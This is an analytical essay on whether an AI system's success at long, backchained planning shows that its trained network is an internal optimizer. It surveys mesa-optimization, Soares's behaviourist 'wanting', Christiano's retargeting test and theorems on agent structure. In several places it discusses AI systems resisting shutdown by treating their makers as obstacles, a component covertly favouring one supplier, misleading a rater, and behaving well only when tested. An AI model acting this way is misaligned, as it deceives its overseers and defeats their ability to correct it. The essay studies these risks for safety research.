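# Does planning by a whole AI system show that its trained network contains an optimizer?

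## Backchaining, internal optimizers and the two readings of the argument

Backchaining is planning backward from a desired outcome. The planner works out what must come immediately before that outcome, then what must come before that, until it reaches the current situation. For example, a traveller who must be at the airport by nine works out which train to catch, then when to take a taxi to the station, then when to set an alarm. Backchaining requires a represented outcome, which is a stored description of the desired end state that the planning process consults.

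One argument about advanced AI is that solving novel, long problems takes backchaining from a represented outcome, so a trained network that can solve them must contain an optimizer with a goal. That would matter for safety, because training may leave a network with a goal its makers did not intend. But many AI systems now keep the goal, the plan or the search outside the network, in text, ordinary software or other agents. Whether such systems confirm or defeat the argument depends on whether it is about the trained network or the whole system. The trained network consists of the neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and what they compute in one pass from input to output. The whole system also includes any memory, software, tools, other agents or people that help produce the behaviour.

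### A six-step plan searched from both ends

Suppose a village council wants its broken water pump running again. The job takes six steps, and the council has ten options at each step. A planner who searches forwards from today faces 10⁶, or a million, sequences, nearly all of which fail to get the pump running. The planner could instead search backwards from the running pump. Suppose each condition could have come about in only two ways. Immediately before "the pump runs" comes either "the old pump has a new seal" or "a new pump stands on the well". Each of those has two possible predecessors, and so on. Six steps back give 2⁶ = 64 chains, fewer than the forward search by a factor of 15,625, and the planner keeps one that reaches back to the present situation.

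Textbooks call the procedure regression planning. *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the exact rule. A subgoal g is a set of conditions. An action a is worth considering if it brings about at least one of them and undoes none of the others. What must hold immediately before a is then

preconditions(a) ∪ (g \ effects(a))

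that is, everything a requires, plus whatever part of g it does not itself supply. If that set contradicts itself, a cannot have been the last step. The chapter's example is a robot that fetches coffee for Sam. The goal is that Sam no longer wants coffee, and only delivering coffee achieves it, which requires the robot to be in the office with coffee in hand. Picking up the coffee cannot be the step just before delivery, because the robot would then be in the coffee shop. So the step before delivery has to be a move. The planner gets this far without knowing where the robot is now.

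The pump example depends heavily on the assumption of two predecessors. In any finite map of situations, every action that leaves one situation enters another, so on average there are as many ways in as ways out. Backward search gains its advantage because a subgoal lists only the conditions that matter, which lets the search ignore actions that affect none of them. Russell (2010), in *Classical Planning*, a chapter of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, gives the example of buying one particular book. Ten-digit ISBNs allow ten billion possible purchases, which an uninformed forward search would have to start listing, while a backward search considers only actions relevant to owning that book. This gain is not guaranteed. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, warns that the backward branching can still be very large, and for some puzzles nobody has an easy way to describe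 the situations one move before the goal.

### Two machines that make the same plan

Imagine two machines that both solve the pump problem by backchaining.

One is a single trained network whose weights encode a description of the goal, a running pump. Its input is a report on the state of the village. In a single pass, successive layers compute the two predecessors of the goal, then the four predecessors of those, and so on up to the 64, and match them against the report. The network then outputs the first action of the matching chain. The input doesn't include the goal, so anyone who wanted the network to plan for a new school roof instead would have to change its weights.

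The other machine is a notebook loop, with the goal written on the top line of a notebook. A short program copies out a line, X, and asks a component what must come immediately before X. The component returns two conditions. The program writes them under X, checks whether either already holds, and if neither does, moves on to the next unanswered line. After at most 63 questions (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), the notebook contains all 64 chains, and the program reads the successful one from the bottom up as a plan. The component may well be a trained network. It receives the goal, "the pump runs", only once, as the X of the first question, and processes it like any other X. It keeps no record of earlier questions. If the top line is changed to "the school has a new roof", the same component, with the same weights, contributes to a plan for a roof.

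An observer who saw only the village reports going in and the pump repairs coming out could not tell the two machines apart.

### What makes a network an internal optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of the kind of optimizer the single-network machine contains. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is itself an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. When training produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". "Internal optimizer" is a plainer term for the same thing.

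Hubinger described the definition as "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Under this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, not on what it reliably brings about. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching, and no search goes on inside it. This makes it harder than it looks to infer a system's structure from its abilities, because the usual evidence is that the system solved a problem.

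Search and an objective can occur separately. A network trained on many repair manuals represents running pumps without steering towards one. *An oversight in risks from learned optimization* argues that search can also occur without setting the aim of the whole network. A language model might run an optimization algorithm as one of many intermediate steps in processing an input, and the criterion of that small search would not be the purpose of everything the model outputs. For example, a network used as the notebook component might answer a difficult "what comes before X?" by searching through candidate conditions and scoring each by whether it leads to X. Read literally, the 2019 definition might count that network as an optimizer during that single pass, with an objective taken from the question. The objection has less force against the 2019 paper's main concern, because Hubinger and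 colleagues define a mesa-objective as the criterion by which the network selects its outputs. But they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

Their definition doesn't require the objective to last for any particular time, but their safety worry is about an objective that forms in training and persists afterwards. They imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. An objective that is supplied with a question and dropped after the answer does not persist in this way. Long tasks also require an objective to persist. *evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* argues that long-horizon work requires "stepping back", which means dropping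 an approach that no longer looks promising and returning to the higher-level goal to pick another. That goal has to be stored somewhere in the meantime, and in the notebook loop it is stored in the top line of the page.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Solving novel, long problems requires backchaining from a represented outcome.
2. This system solves novel, long problems.
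3. So this system contains both a backchaining search and a represented outcome.
4. What the whole system must contain, the trained network must contain.
5. So the trained network contains both, and is an internal optimizer.

The usual support for the opening premise is that no one can prepare a response to every obstacle in advance, so a system has to store the outcome and compute strategies as obstacles arise. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* uses this reasoning. Proponents word the argument differently, however, and not all of them make a claim about internal structure.

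The premise is too strict about direction. Planning researchers assumed from about 1961 to about 1998 that forward search was too inefficient to be practical, and Russell shows why with an air cargo problem. Moving twenty packages between two of ten airports takes 41 simple actions, but with around 2,000 possible actions at each point, the search graph has about 2,000⁴¹ nodes. Forward search became feasible when researchers discovered that software could derive good heuristics, or estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, from the description of the problem. Which direction takes less search depends on the branching and on the quality of the heuristics, according to Monmouth University's *Intelligent Systems Lecture Notes*. Language models even seem to have had a bias towards planning forwards, since *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found them consistently worse at planning backwards.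 Its remedy was to have the model flip the problem and plan forwards through the flipped version. Generating candidate plans from both directions, with the model checking its own work, raised success rates by 4 to 24% over forward planning alone in three domains.

The premise is easier to defend if it is weakened to "requires a search that consults a represented outcome", because even a forward planner with a heuristic needs a description of the goal to measure the distance to it. This change doesn't affect the later steps of the argument, which is where the problem lies.

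On the system reading, the backchaining argument is about the whole system that solves the problem, and it ends at step 3. The notebook loop supports this claim, since the outcome is on the page and the search runs through the program, the page and the component's answers. On the network reading, the argument is about the internal structure of the trained network, so it must continue to step 5, which depends on the bridging premise in step 4. That premise is trivially true for the single-network machine, because the network is the whole system, but it is false for the notebook loop. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts the fallacy of division. For example, a committee can be evenly split although no member of it is.

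A defender of the network reading could give up the bridging premise as a rule and argue that training tends to put the search inside anyway. Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of why it might. Let P be the optimization power that training can spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let N be the number of different situations the network must handle, each needing its own policy. Let x be the amount of searching the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) what it costs training to build a network that searches that much. Training then favours the x that maximizes

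(P − f(x)) / N + x

Varied problems favour search at the moment of use over habits fixed in advance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose P = 1,000, f(x) = 10x and the network can do at most 100 units of search. When N = 5, the expression equals 200 − x, so the best network does no searching, but when N = 20 it equals 50 + x/2, so the best network searches as much as it can.

This is a real consideration, though the model's inventors say it rests on many questionable simplifications. It also applies less to the notebook loop than to a network working alone. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building a search into the software around the learned part might reduce the benefit of learning another one inside it, and in the loop the program already provides the search.

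### What the notebook loop refutes

The philosopher John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, in which premises give good support to a conclusion that further information can still overturn. He distinguished two ways of overturning it. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* starts with someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan is a rebutting defeater because it gives a reason to think the conclusion false. Now suppose the only evidence against the conclusion is the word of Herbert, an ornithologist, and a reliable friend, Simon, says Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater. It removes the reason for believing Herbert without giving any reason to think he is wrong, since an incompetent man can be right by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes undercutting as a reason to doubt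 that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in a given case.

The notebook loop is a counterexample to the claim that every network taking part in backchaining must hold the goal, because one of its components does not. A particular network in a particular product may still be an internal optimizer, but the loop shows that success at long problems is not sufficient evidence that it is.

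Suppose the weights of the notebook component also encode a search for plans that send money to one particular supplier. When a condition has more than two possible predecessors, the component could return the pair that leads towards that supplier. The notebook would still contain a sound plan for a pump, and nothing written in it would reveal the search. A network may also plan internally, whatever the software around it does, and finding out requires evidence about the network itself.

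### Four questions for every case

Real systems divide the work less neatly than these two machines. The same four questions apply to each real system, and the answers can be compared with those for the imaginary pair.

| Question | Single network | Notebook loop |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the system store the goal? | In the weights | On the top line of the notebook |
| Where does the search run? | In the layers, during one pass | In the program and the notebook, over as many as 63 calls |
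| What persists between steps? | The goal, in the weights; the network works out the plan afresh on each pass | The goal and the growing plan, in the notebook; the component retains only its general knowledge of what leads to what |
| What did training select? | Weights whose outputs get the pump running | Weights that name correct predecessors, one question at a time |

A diagram of the finished machine can answer three of the four questions, but not the one about training. Suppose the developers stop grading the notebook component on single answers and instead train it inside the loop, rewarding it whenever the pump ends up running. The notebook and the program are unchanged. But training now favours any weights that lead to running pumps, including weights that make the component infer the plan's purpose from the wording of X and do its own search ahead. It is uncertain whether training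 would find such weights. Hubinger and colleagues point out that methods which improve a network by small adjustments can reach an internal optimizer only if nearly every adjustment along the way helps, and a half-built search may not help at all. If training did find such weights, the goal would be in both the top line and the weights, and a new top line about a school roof would leave the goal in the weights unchanged.

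## The 2023–2024 exchange over long tasks and wanting

By late 2023, language models (networks that learn by predicting text) could write essays and working code without appearing to want anything. Some people asked when those who had predicted that AI would pursue goals would change their minds. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, answered that November in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He pointed out that AI systems were also bad at long tasks, and claimed that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact". An AI that became good at long tasks would therefore show more signs of wanting things.

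His critics replied that a system can complete long tasks even if its trained network does not want the result. Much of the disagreement depended on whether "the AI" meant the whole system or only the trained network.

### Soares on obstacles and targets

Soares's examples of long tasks are large engineering projects of a new kind and a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. Plans for such tasks go wrong. In the village with the broken pump, the council might decide to fit a new seal, then find that the shop has none, the road to the next town has flooded and the mechanic is ill. A planner who takes up a different aim after each setback will rarely end up with a running pump. The chances are much better if the planner keeps the same aim and works out a new route from the present situation.

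Soares calls this persistent return to a target wanting in the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it reliably brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever the mechanism. He borrows an illustration from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals without any theory of its inner workings. Wanting of this kind comes in degrees. Soares says a chess program has some because it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

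He says explicitly that he is making no claim about an AI's internal states. He and Yudkowsky kept to this in 2025, when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3* says that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by anticipating obstacles, adapting to them and staying on course. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

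A few paragraphs after his disclaimer, Soares describes a planner that sticks to its long-term plans through every obstacle, and he finds it "hard to imagine that you don't contain some reasonably strong optimization". This sounds like a claim about internal structure, and it would conflict with the disclaimer if "you" meant the trained network, since the network in the notebook loop has no plan to stick to. The two passages are consistent if "you" means whatever makes and carries out the plan. In the notebook example that is the whole loop, which does contain strong optimization. Soares's reasoning therefore supports the system reading, and a reader who takes him to have shown something about the weights has added the bridging premise.

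Soares also claims that the target an AI pursues need not be the one its makers trained it on or asked for. He admits that he offers even less argument for this. His evidence is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later they invented birth control. Soares expects an AI to end up with a similar mix of aims that went along with success in training. He writes that its makers will be one more obstacle to it when they try to shut it down.

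The safety worry depends on this further claim. A system that must keep pursuing some target may be harmless if its users wrote the target in a notebook, because they can cross it out. The danger comes from a target that nobody wrote down, which would most obviously be stored in the network's weights.

Success at long tasks is also weak evidence about how a system will respond to being shut down. One commenter on the post pointed out that if a system achieves an outcome with probability p, an obstacle that always defeats it can arise in at most 1 − p of its attempts. A system that succeeds 95% of the time must therefore cope with any obstacle that arises more than 5% of the time. But if its makers try to switch it off in one attempt out of 10,000, its success rate doesn't show what it will do then. Soares expects skill with ordinary obstacles to carry over to this one. It might, but that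 depends on how the system overcomes obstacles, which his definition deliberately leaves out.

### Gillen and Barnett on hard tasks

In January 2024 Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett set out a fuller version of the argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They consider scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. In such a project very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed, and the obstacles are new and unlike one another. The people who set the task can describe it only by its outcome. Nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, but people can write down a test of success, such as whether a treatment removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

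They give two reasons for thinking that an AI must work out its strategies during the project rather than memorize them. The first is that memorizing can take more computation. Suppose that working out a response to an obstacle takes one unit of computation, that a million different obstacles could arise, and that each project runs into 50 of them. Preparing every response in advance takes a million units, while responding on the spot takes 50 per project, so preparation uses less computation only after 20,000 projects. The second reason is that nobody can foresee every kind of obstacle, so a memorized stock of responses will have gaps.

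Gillen and Barnett allow that such a system may pursue its outcome imperfectly. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but stay down after a hard shove. They thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, looked outcome-directed on tasks close to its training but often stopped looking that way when something new came up.

They also define what makes a goal an outcome goal. Let A stand for the AI's early actions, S for a short sequence of later states of the world, and G for whether the AI has achieved the goal. Then G is an outcome goal if

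P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

Once someone knows the later states, learning the actions gives no further information about whether the AI has met the goal. If the village pump runs all through June, the council has what it wanted, whether the mechanic fitted a new seal or bought a new pump. Whether anyone broke a rule such as "never pay a bribe", however, depends on the actions and their immediate circumstances, not on the state of the pump in June. Many real goals combine a desired outcome with constraints on actions. In chess, for instance, a player tries to reach checkmate using only legal moves.

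Gillen and Barnett write that a goal is "a representation inside the AI", while an outcome is a state of the real world. That phrase doesn't require the network reading, though it suggests it when read alone. The equation only describes what kind of condition G is, and the words "the pump runs" on the top line of a notebook satisfy it as well as any pattern in a network's weights would. Their conclusion is also about behaviour: a powerful AI will act much as if it chose its actions to produce particular outcomes. They later say that they haven't described how such an AI works internally because they expect it to be a mess, as it is in humans. The argument from hard tasks therefore needs only the system reading, where "the AI" means whatever carries out the project.

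They need more than that for their argument about training, which is that training a network on its behaviour is an imprecise way to give it a goal, so it is likely to end up with an unintended one. This presupposes that training sets the goal, but in the notebook loop a person sets it by writing a line of text. Training still affects how well the component understands that line and how faithfully it helps. It could also put a rival goal in the weights, but hard tasks alone don't show that it will.

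In one of their examples, Gillen and Barnett imagine a person who nominally decides what an AI will learn next, but who doesn't follow the research and simply trains the AI on whatever it requests. They count this as the AI directing its own learning, with the person as a puppet, because the AI makes the decisions. This standard doesn't place the boundary of the AI at the edge of the network. If a network supplies one step at a time to a program, and the program and its notes determine what the steps are for, then the network is only part of the AI that does the science.

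### Christiano's test and his charge of equivocation

Paul Christiano, who then headed the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, raised the main objection to Soares in the discussion that followed. He imagined a system that, when asked, can name the action likely to produce the most X. It isn't clear that this system wants X. Someone could test this by asking it the same question about Y. If its answers still steer towards X, or towards some third thing, it has a goal of the kind that matters for safety. If they serve Y just as well, it is merely good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes.

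In the retargeting test, a tester changes only the externally stated goal and checks whether all of the behaviour follows the change. The notebook loop passes, while the single network has no stated goal to change and goes on repairing pumps. If the notebook component contains a hidden search for plans that send money to one supplier, only part of the loop's behaviour follows the change. With "the school has a new roof" on the top line, the loop produces a plan for a roof, but the tiles come from the same supplier as the pump seals did.

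A component's behaviour can stay the same across tasks without reflecting a goal, though. For example, it might give measurements in metres for both pumps and roofs out of habit. To tell a habit from a goal, the tester can put an obstacle in the component's way. If the usual supplier runs out of tiles and the component starts proposing plans in which that supplier imports some, then, in Soares's sense, the component wants the money to go to that supplier.

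Passing Christiano's test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the component favours its supplier in one request out of a hundred, a tester who tries 50 different goals has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. That chance is higher if the component can recognize a test and behave well during it. The test is still better evidence about the network than success at long tasks, because a network could contribute to the same successful plan whether or not it had its own goal.

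Christiano used this distinction to accuse Soares's side of changing the meaning of "want" partway through an argument. Written out, the argument he objected to is:

1. If people use an AI system to achieve a long task, the overall system wanted to achieve it.
2. If an AI wants something, it will undermine tests and safety measures that stand in its way.
3. So an AI system that achieves long tasks will undermine such tests and measures.

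The opening line is true more or less by definition, and it covers systems that take their goal from a prompt, the text a user gives a language model. A user can change what such a system wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants. So the line about undermining safety measures requires a stronger kind of wanting, in which the goal stays the same when the prompt changes. The conclusion follows only if "want" means the same thing in both lines.

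This is a good objection to the three-line argument, and it matches the gap between the system reading and the network reading. It is less clear that Soares makes that argument. He separates the claim that an AI must pursue some target from the claim that it will be the wrong target. But his closing picture of an AI that treats shutdown as an obstacle depends on both claims, and he supports the second with little more than the analogy with human evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Soares's post in December 2024, thought its central point was correct and obvious. An investor who complains that AI can't yet run a company and a worried observer who is reassured by AI's lack of drive are responding to the same fact. Byrnes nevertheless voted against including the post in a collection of the year's best, partly because it was unclear what Soares was arguing for and many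 commenters seemed to have misunderstood him. He also listed ways an AI might want a long-term outcome without being dangerous. For example, it might want even more strongly to act with integrity, or its wants might take a form that never made betrayal look attractive.

Christiano did expect more capable AI systems to be more likely to want things, but he attributed this to training rather than to the length of the task. He thought that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. On this view, people should look at what training selected, and every new language model provides some evidence.

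Christiano was also unimpressed by the example of foreshadowing. An author can decide what will happen in the last book, write it down, and then work hints into the earlier ones, and he thought none of this looked especially hard for a language model. His point was about difficulty, but in his method the outcome is also represented in a note, which the author can consult while writing each chapter.

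### A goal that comes from a prompt

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, accepted much of what the critics said but still defended Soares. He thought they were describing a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want, in a way that people can inspect and control. Such a system would be very safe, but it would still want things, and Soares's title was about wanting, whether or not it was hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo proposed first settling whether ability at long tasks goes with wanting, then debating whether people could see and control what future systems wanted.

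Heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful behaviour, made him doubt that an AI's wants would stay as controllable as they were. Much of his hope for a technical solution lay in building powerful systems whose chain of thought (the text a model writes and reads back as it works) faithfully shows what they want.

Kokotajlo's defence of Soares's title works by reading it as a claim about the whole AI system, and that reading leaves little to disagree about. A critic replied that if this was all Soares meant, it would be better to show people language-model agents that already achieved goals, and to warn them that more competent agents would be frightening if they wanted something that conflicted with what humans want. Kokotajlo answered that he already told people almost exactly that.

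But the link between long tasks and wanting becomes much less informative once "wanting" includes doing what a prompt says, and it provides no evidence about control. Someone who knew only that a system had completed a six-month project could conclude that it wanted to complete the project, but couldn't tell whether a new prompt would change its aim.

Another defence was that anything able to answer hard questions must want something, even if it doesn't want what the questions are about. A commenter had said that he could think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. The reply was that he would still have a goal, such as answering the question, and behind that the ordinary goals of a human being. An AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and "answer questions" was unlikely to be the main one. This is a claim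 about the network, as the network reading requires, but the evidence for it is an analogy with people. A person who answers a question has had a life before it and expects one afterwards, while the notebook component keeps nothing from the questions it processes. It could have a lasting goal in its weights, but answering well is not enough to show that it does.

### Drawing the box round the model, then round the system

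The critics also explained how a system could do long tasks without a long-term goal in its network. One of them argued that a system's core components need not want its long-run goal, and that this was common in firms and in language-model agents. Someone objected that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The critic granted this but doubted that any of them needed to want the long-run result, and thought that a want's time horizon matters a great deal for how dangerous it is.

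The critic gave the example of developers training an AI to pursue an objective over six months. A person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates its actions by how useful they look for the objective. At 40 hours a week, that comes to about 1,040 ratings, all given before anyone knows how the project ended. The critic expected this training to produce an AI that wants the rater to approve of its next action, or something similar, rather than one that wants the six-month outcome. That expectation is reasonable, but wanting approval has its own risks, since an AI can win approval by misleading the rater. The method might also perform worse, because a rater may mark down a good action that looks odd. The critic acknowledged this drawback and thought its size was uncertain. Grading on final results also has a drawback, since each six-month attempt yields only one grade.

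A different commenter, trying to state Soares's side fairly, made the point about boundaries most directly. The commenter said that if you draw a box round a language model that has no goals about the outside world, the inputs and outputs crossing its edge will show no worrying kind of wanting. But if the box also includes a scaffold, the software that calls the model repeatedly, keeps its notes and goal, and carries out its outputs, then the behaviour of the larger system might fit the description of a worrying kind of wanting very well. The commenter added that people have a reason to keep improving the larger system's ability to overcome obstacles and to give it more freedom to act. If they did this often enough, they could end up with dangerous optimization power without ever training a network that had goals about the world. The commenter didn't expect this to happen, and thought that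 builders would have attractive and safer alternatives at many points.

This thought experiment counts against the network reading, but a scaffold with a harmful goal written on its top line can still do harm through a network that has no goals. People can fix this by reading and changing the top line, whereas they would have to find and remove a goal in the weights.

A comment elsewhere in the discussion described a calculator built into a larger machine that pursues some outcome in the world. The machine is more than a tool, but the calculator inside it is still a tool. By the commenter's standard, a trained network is like the calculator if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of containing a powerful optimizer that resists correction. The commenter thought that networks trained only to predict varied text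 mostly meet this standard and that agents trained on rare, distant rewards don't. Like Christiano, the commenter emphasized what training selected.

Soares's own example of chess shows how much depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A commenter pointed out that a chess program does nothing if its opponent overturns the board or refuses to move the pieces. If the program still counts as wanting to win, then knowing what an AI wants is very little help in predicting how it will act in the world. If it doesn't count, then an AI can plan far ahead without wanting. Soares can reply that wanting comes in degrees and that the program wants checkmate only against the obstacles it can meet, which are legal moves. But then the same program would want more if someone connected it to a camera and a robot arm and taught the arm to set the board upright, even though its search for good moves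 would be exactly the same. Another commenter concluded more generally that wanting in the behaviourist sense depends on an AI's connection to the world as well as on its thinking, and suspected that it was therefore the wrong property to study.

### Plans too large to write out in advance

The critics assume that someone can get useful answers out of a network without giving it the whole job. Soares had argued against a similar idea, that of an oracle, in an earlier comment that one of his defenders quoted. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions and could supply a complete plan for people to follow.

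Soares argued that the world is too large and chaotic for a complete plan. A plan for a biologist who will carry out 20 experiments, each with 10 possible results, would need 10²⁰ branches to cover every combination of results, and only one of those combinations will occur. A surprising result may also force the biologist to rethink what the experiments are about, and a planner who wrote everything down in advance would have to do that rethinking for every possible surprise. Soares described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan, because "Do the experiment and think about the result" replaces an impossibly large tree.

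He concluded that an oracle faced with a hard enough task has few possible answers. It may be useless because it finds no plan or runs out of memory and time. It may supply a plan that includes running a reasoner as events unfold, and people must then make sure that reasoner is safe. Or it may ask people to keep feeding it observations and give them actions one at a time, which they probably won't understand. In that case, calling it an oracle only gives people false comfort.

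The argument is convincing about the whole system. A fixed list of instructions is not enough for a long project, so something has to think along the way. But the argument does not show that whatever does the thinking must also hold the goal.

Christiano replied that people could ask, at each point, which action would now maximize the expected amount of X. Asking many times as events unfold didn't seem to him very different from asking once. The notebook loop shows how this works. Suppose 20 setbacks occur while the village is repairing its pump. After each one, the program clears the page below the top line, enters the new situation and starts again. Counting the original plan, it asks the component at most 21 × 63 = 1,323 questions. The whole system has then returned to its target 20 times, as Soares says a successful system must, but the component never has, because it has only answered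 questions about what comes before what.

The rejoinder works for the goal, but a long project must carry forward more than that. If a surprising experiment changes how the biologist thinks, the new way of thinking has to last until the next question. Written notes can hold much of it. But Gillen and Barnett argue that new science requires an AI to learn skills as well as facts, and to direct that learning itself. They mention the physicists on the atomic bomb project, who had to invent a method of estimating difficult integrals by random sampling. If notes store such skills poorly, developers will want to update the weights during the project. Training would then continue while the system works, so the question of what training selects would arise again.

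Soares's remark about actions that people can't understand also counts somewhat against Christiano's position. If the network had an aim of its own, every request for an obscure next step would give it another chance to serve that aim. This is a good reason to care whether the network has such an aim, but neither this point nor Soares's argument about plans is evidence that it does.

### The scaffolding prediction by 2026

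Another of Soares's critics wanted predictions that could show which side was right, and offered some. He expected most agency in practice to come from scaffolding rather than from the model itself. The scaffolding would prompt for agency directly, by having a language model plan, criticize the plan, carry it out, review what happened and start again.

He also thought there was a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems could write novels that blinded judges preferred, at least half the time, to one picked at random from a typical American bookstore. If that happened, he was 85% confident that AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone objected that nobody had said how to measure whether an AI is tool-like, and that this was almost the whole disagreement. The critic suggested letting people adjudicate a bet, or asking a sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed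 to want things. Comparing novels can show what a system is able to write, but not where its goal is.

The critic's prediction about scaffolding has turned out half right. As he foresaw, the systems that do long tasks in 2026 typically consist of a language model that ordinary software calls repeatedly, with files, notes and tools around it and a goal stated in text. But he expected the software to make the model act as an agent by prompting it for each stage, and developers have since trained much of that behaviour into the model through reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The resulting models often make a plan, check it and try another approach without a scaffold that tells them to. Persistence in the face of obstacles, the behaviour Soares cared about, now comes partly from the network.

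The goal need not have moved with it. Training can make a network persistently pursue whatever its prompt asks for, and such a network would still pass the retargeting test. But training can also reward one result so consistently that the network pursues it whatever the prompt says. Kokotajlo's doubt about reinforcement learning concerned this second possibility, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did when he raised it.

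## Look-up tables, wasps and the theorems on agent structure

Soares and his critics argued from examples. Other researchers have looked for a proof that anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. In a short 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what either phrase should mean. One meaning he suggested for the architecture was a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Dovetail, a research group that took up the question, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*.

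A proof that behaviour guarantees structure could replace the bridging premise in the backchaining argument. People could then infer an internal optimizer from success alone, provided the proof applied to the trained network.

### The card index and the wasp

The obvious counterexample is a look-up table, which pairs every possible sequence of observations with an action. The village council could keep one as a card index. A clerk would find the card that matches all the reports so far and read off the next repair. A complete index would get the pump running as reliably as any planner, though it would contain no search process and no goal.

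Garrabrant didn't count this as a direct counterexample. Somebody had to work out what to write on each card, and perhaps only an agent-like process can do that. Suppose instead that a machine prints every possible index. With 100 cards and ten possible repairs there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and the machine can print them without any information about pumps. But someone then has to search for an index that works. Garrabrant's longer conjecture, which allows for both cases, is that if a program implements agent-like behaviour, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention.

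The Sphex wasp raises the same difficulty. She drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the nest, and then comes out to fetch it. As philosophers usually tell the story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the nest again, however often this happens. Her routine feeds her young, but she doesn't seem to understand what it is for. A commenter asked Garrabrant whether the wasp was part of a larger agent that had done its searching through generations of ancestral wasps. He replied that he wanted his idea of agent-like architecture to be general enough to include evolution.

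Each widening protects the conjecture from a counterexample but also weakens what it implies about the object being examined. If the architecture has to be in the program, a card index that works refutes the conjecture. If the architecture can also be in the program's history, the conjecture survives but no longer predicts that the index contains a search. If it can also be in the process that drew attention to the index, the conjecture doesn't even imply that the index's maker did any searching.

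Training, like evolution, is a search, so if evolution counts as agent-like, training presumably does too. Every trained network, including one that only labels photographs, then satisfies the conjecture through its clause about history. The conjecture therefore can't be used to determine whether a particular network is an internal optimizer.

Garrabrant also suggested that evolution may be unable to produce much more than Sphex-like behaviour without building an optimizer into the animal. Such a limit would make the claim informative again. The suggestion resembles Gillen and Barnett's argument that a memorized stock of responses will have gaps. To test it, someone would need to measure how much behaviour fits into a fixed routine of a given size.

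### Putting the structure back inside

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a stricter version of the problem. It is to prove that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states very probably has an internal world model and an internal search process. Wentworth defines the search process as a distinct part of the system that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan, while exchanging almost no other information with the rest of the system. The world model must also be a distinct part, which the search can query. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts "gets no credit".

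This search process receives its goal from elsewhere, so even a complete proof would not show where the goal is stored. It could be in another part of the same network or, if the system includes a notebook, written there.

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described a case in which the search is hard to locate. A central computer sends out simple robots that gather some resource by following fixed routines. Each day it deploys more robots like the ones that gathered most. The fleet steadily improves, though no robot plans anything. If there is a world model, it is somehow distributed across the computer, the robots and the land they work on. Flint then imagined speeding this up by having the computer use the robots' video to train a predictor of how well a routine will do, then search for routines predicted to do well. The central computer now contains an obvious world model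 and an obvious search, but the individual robots still contain neither.

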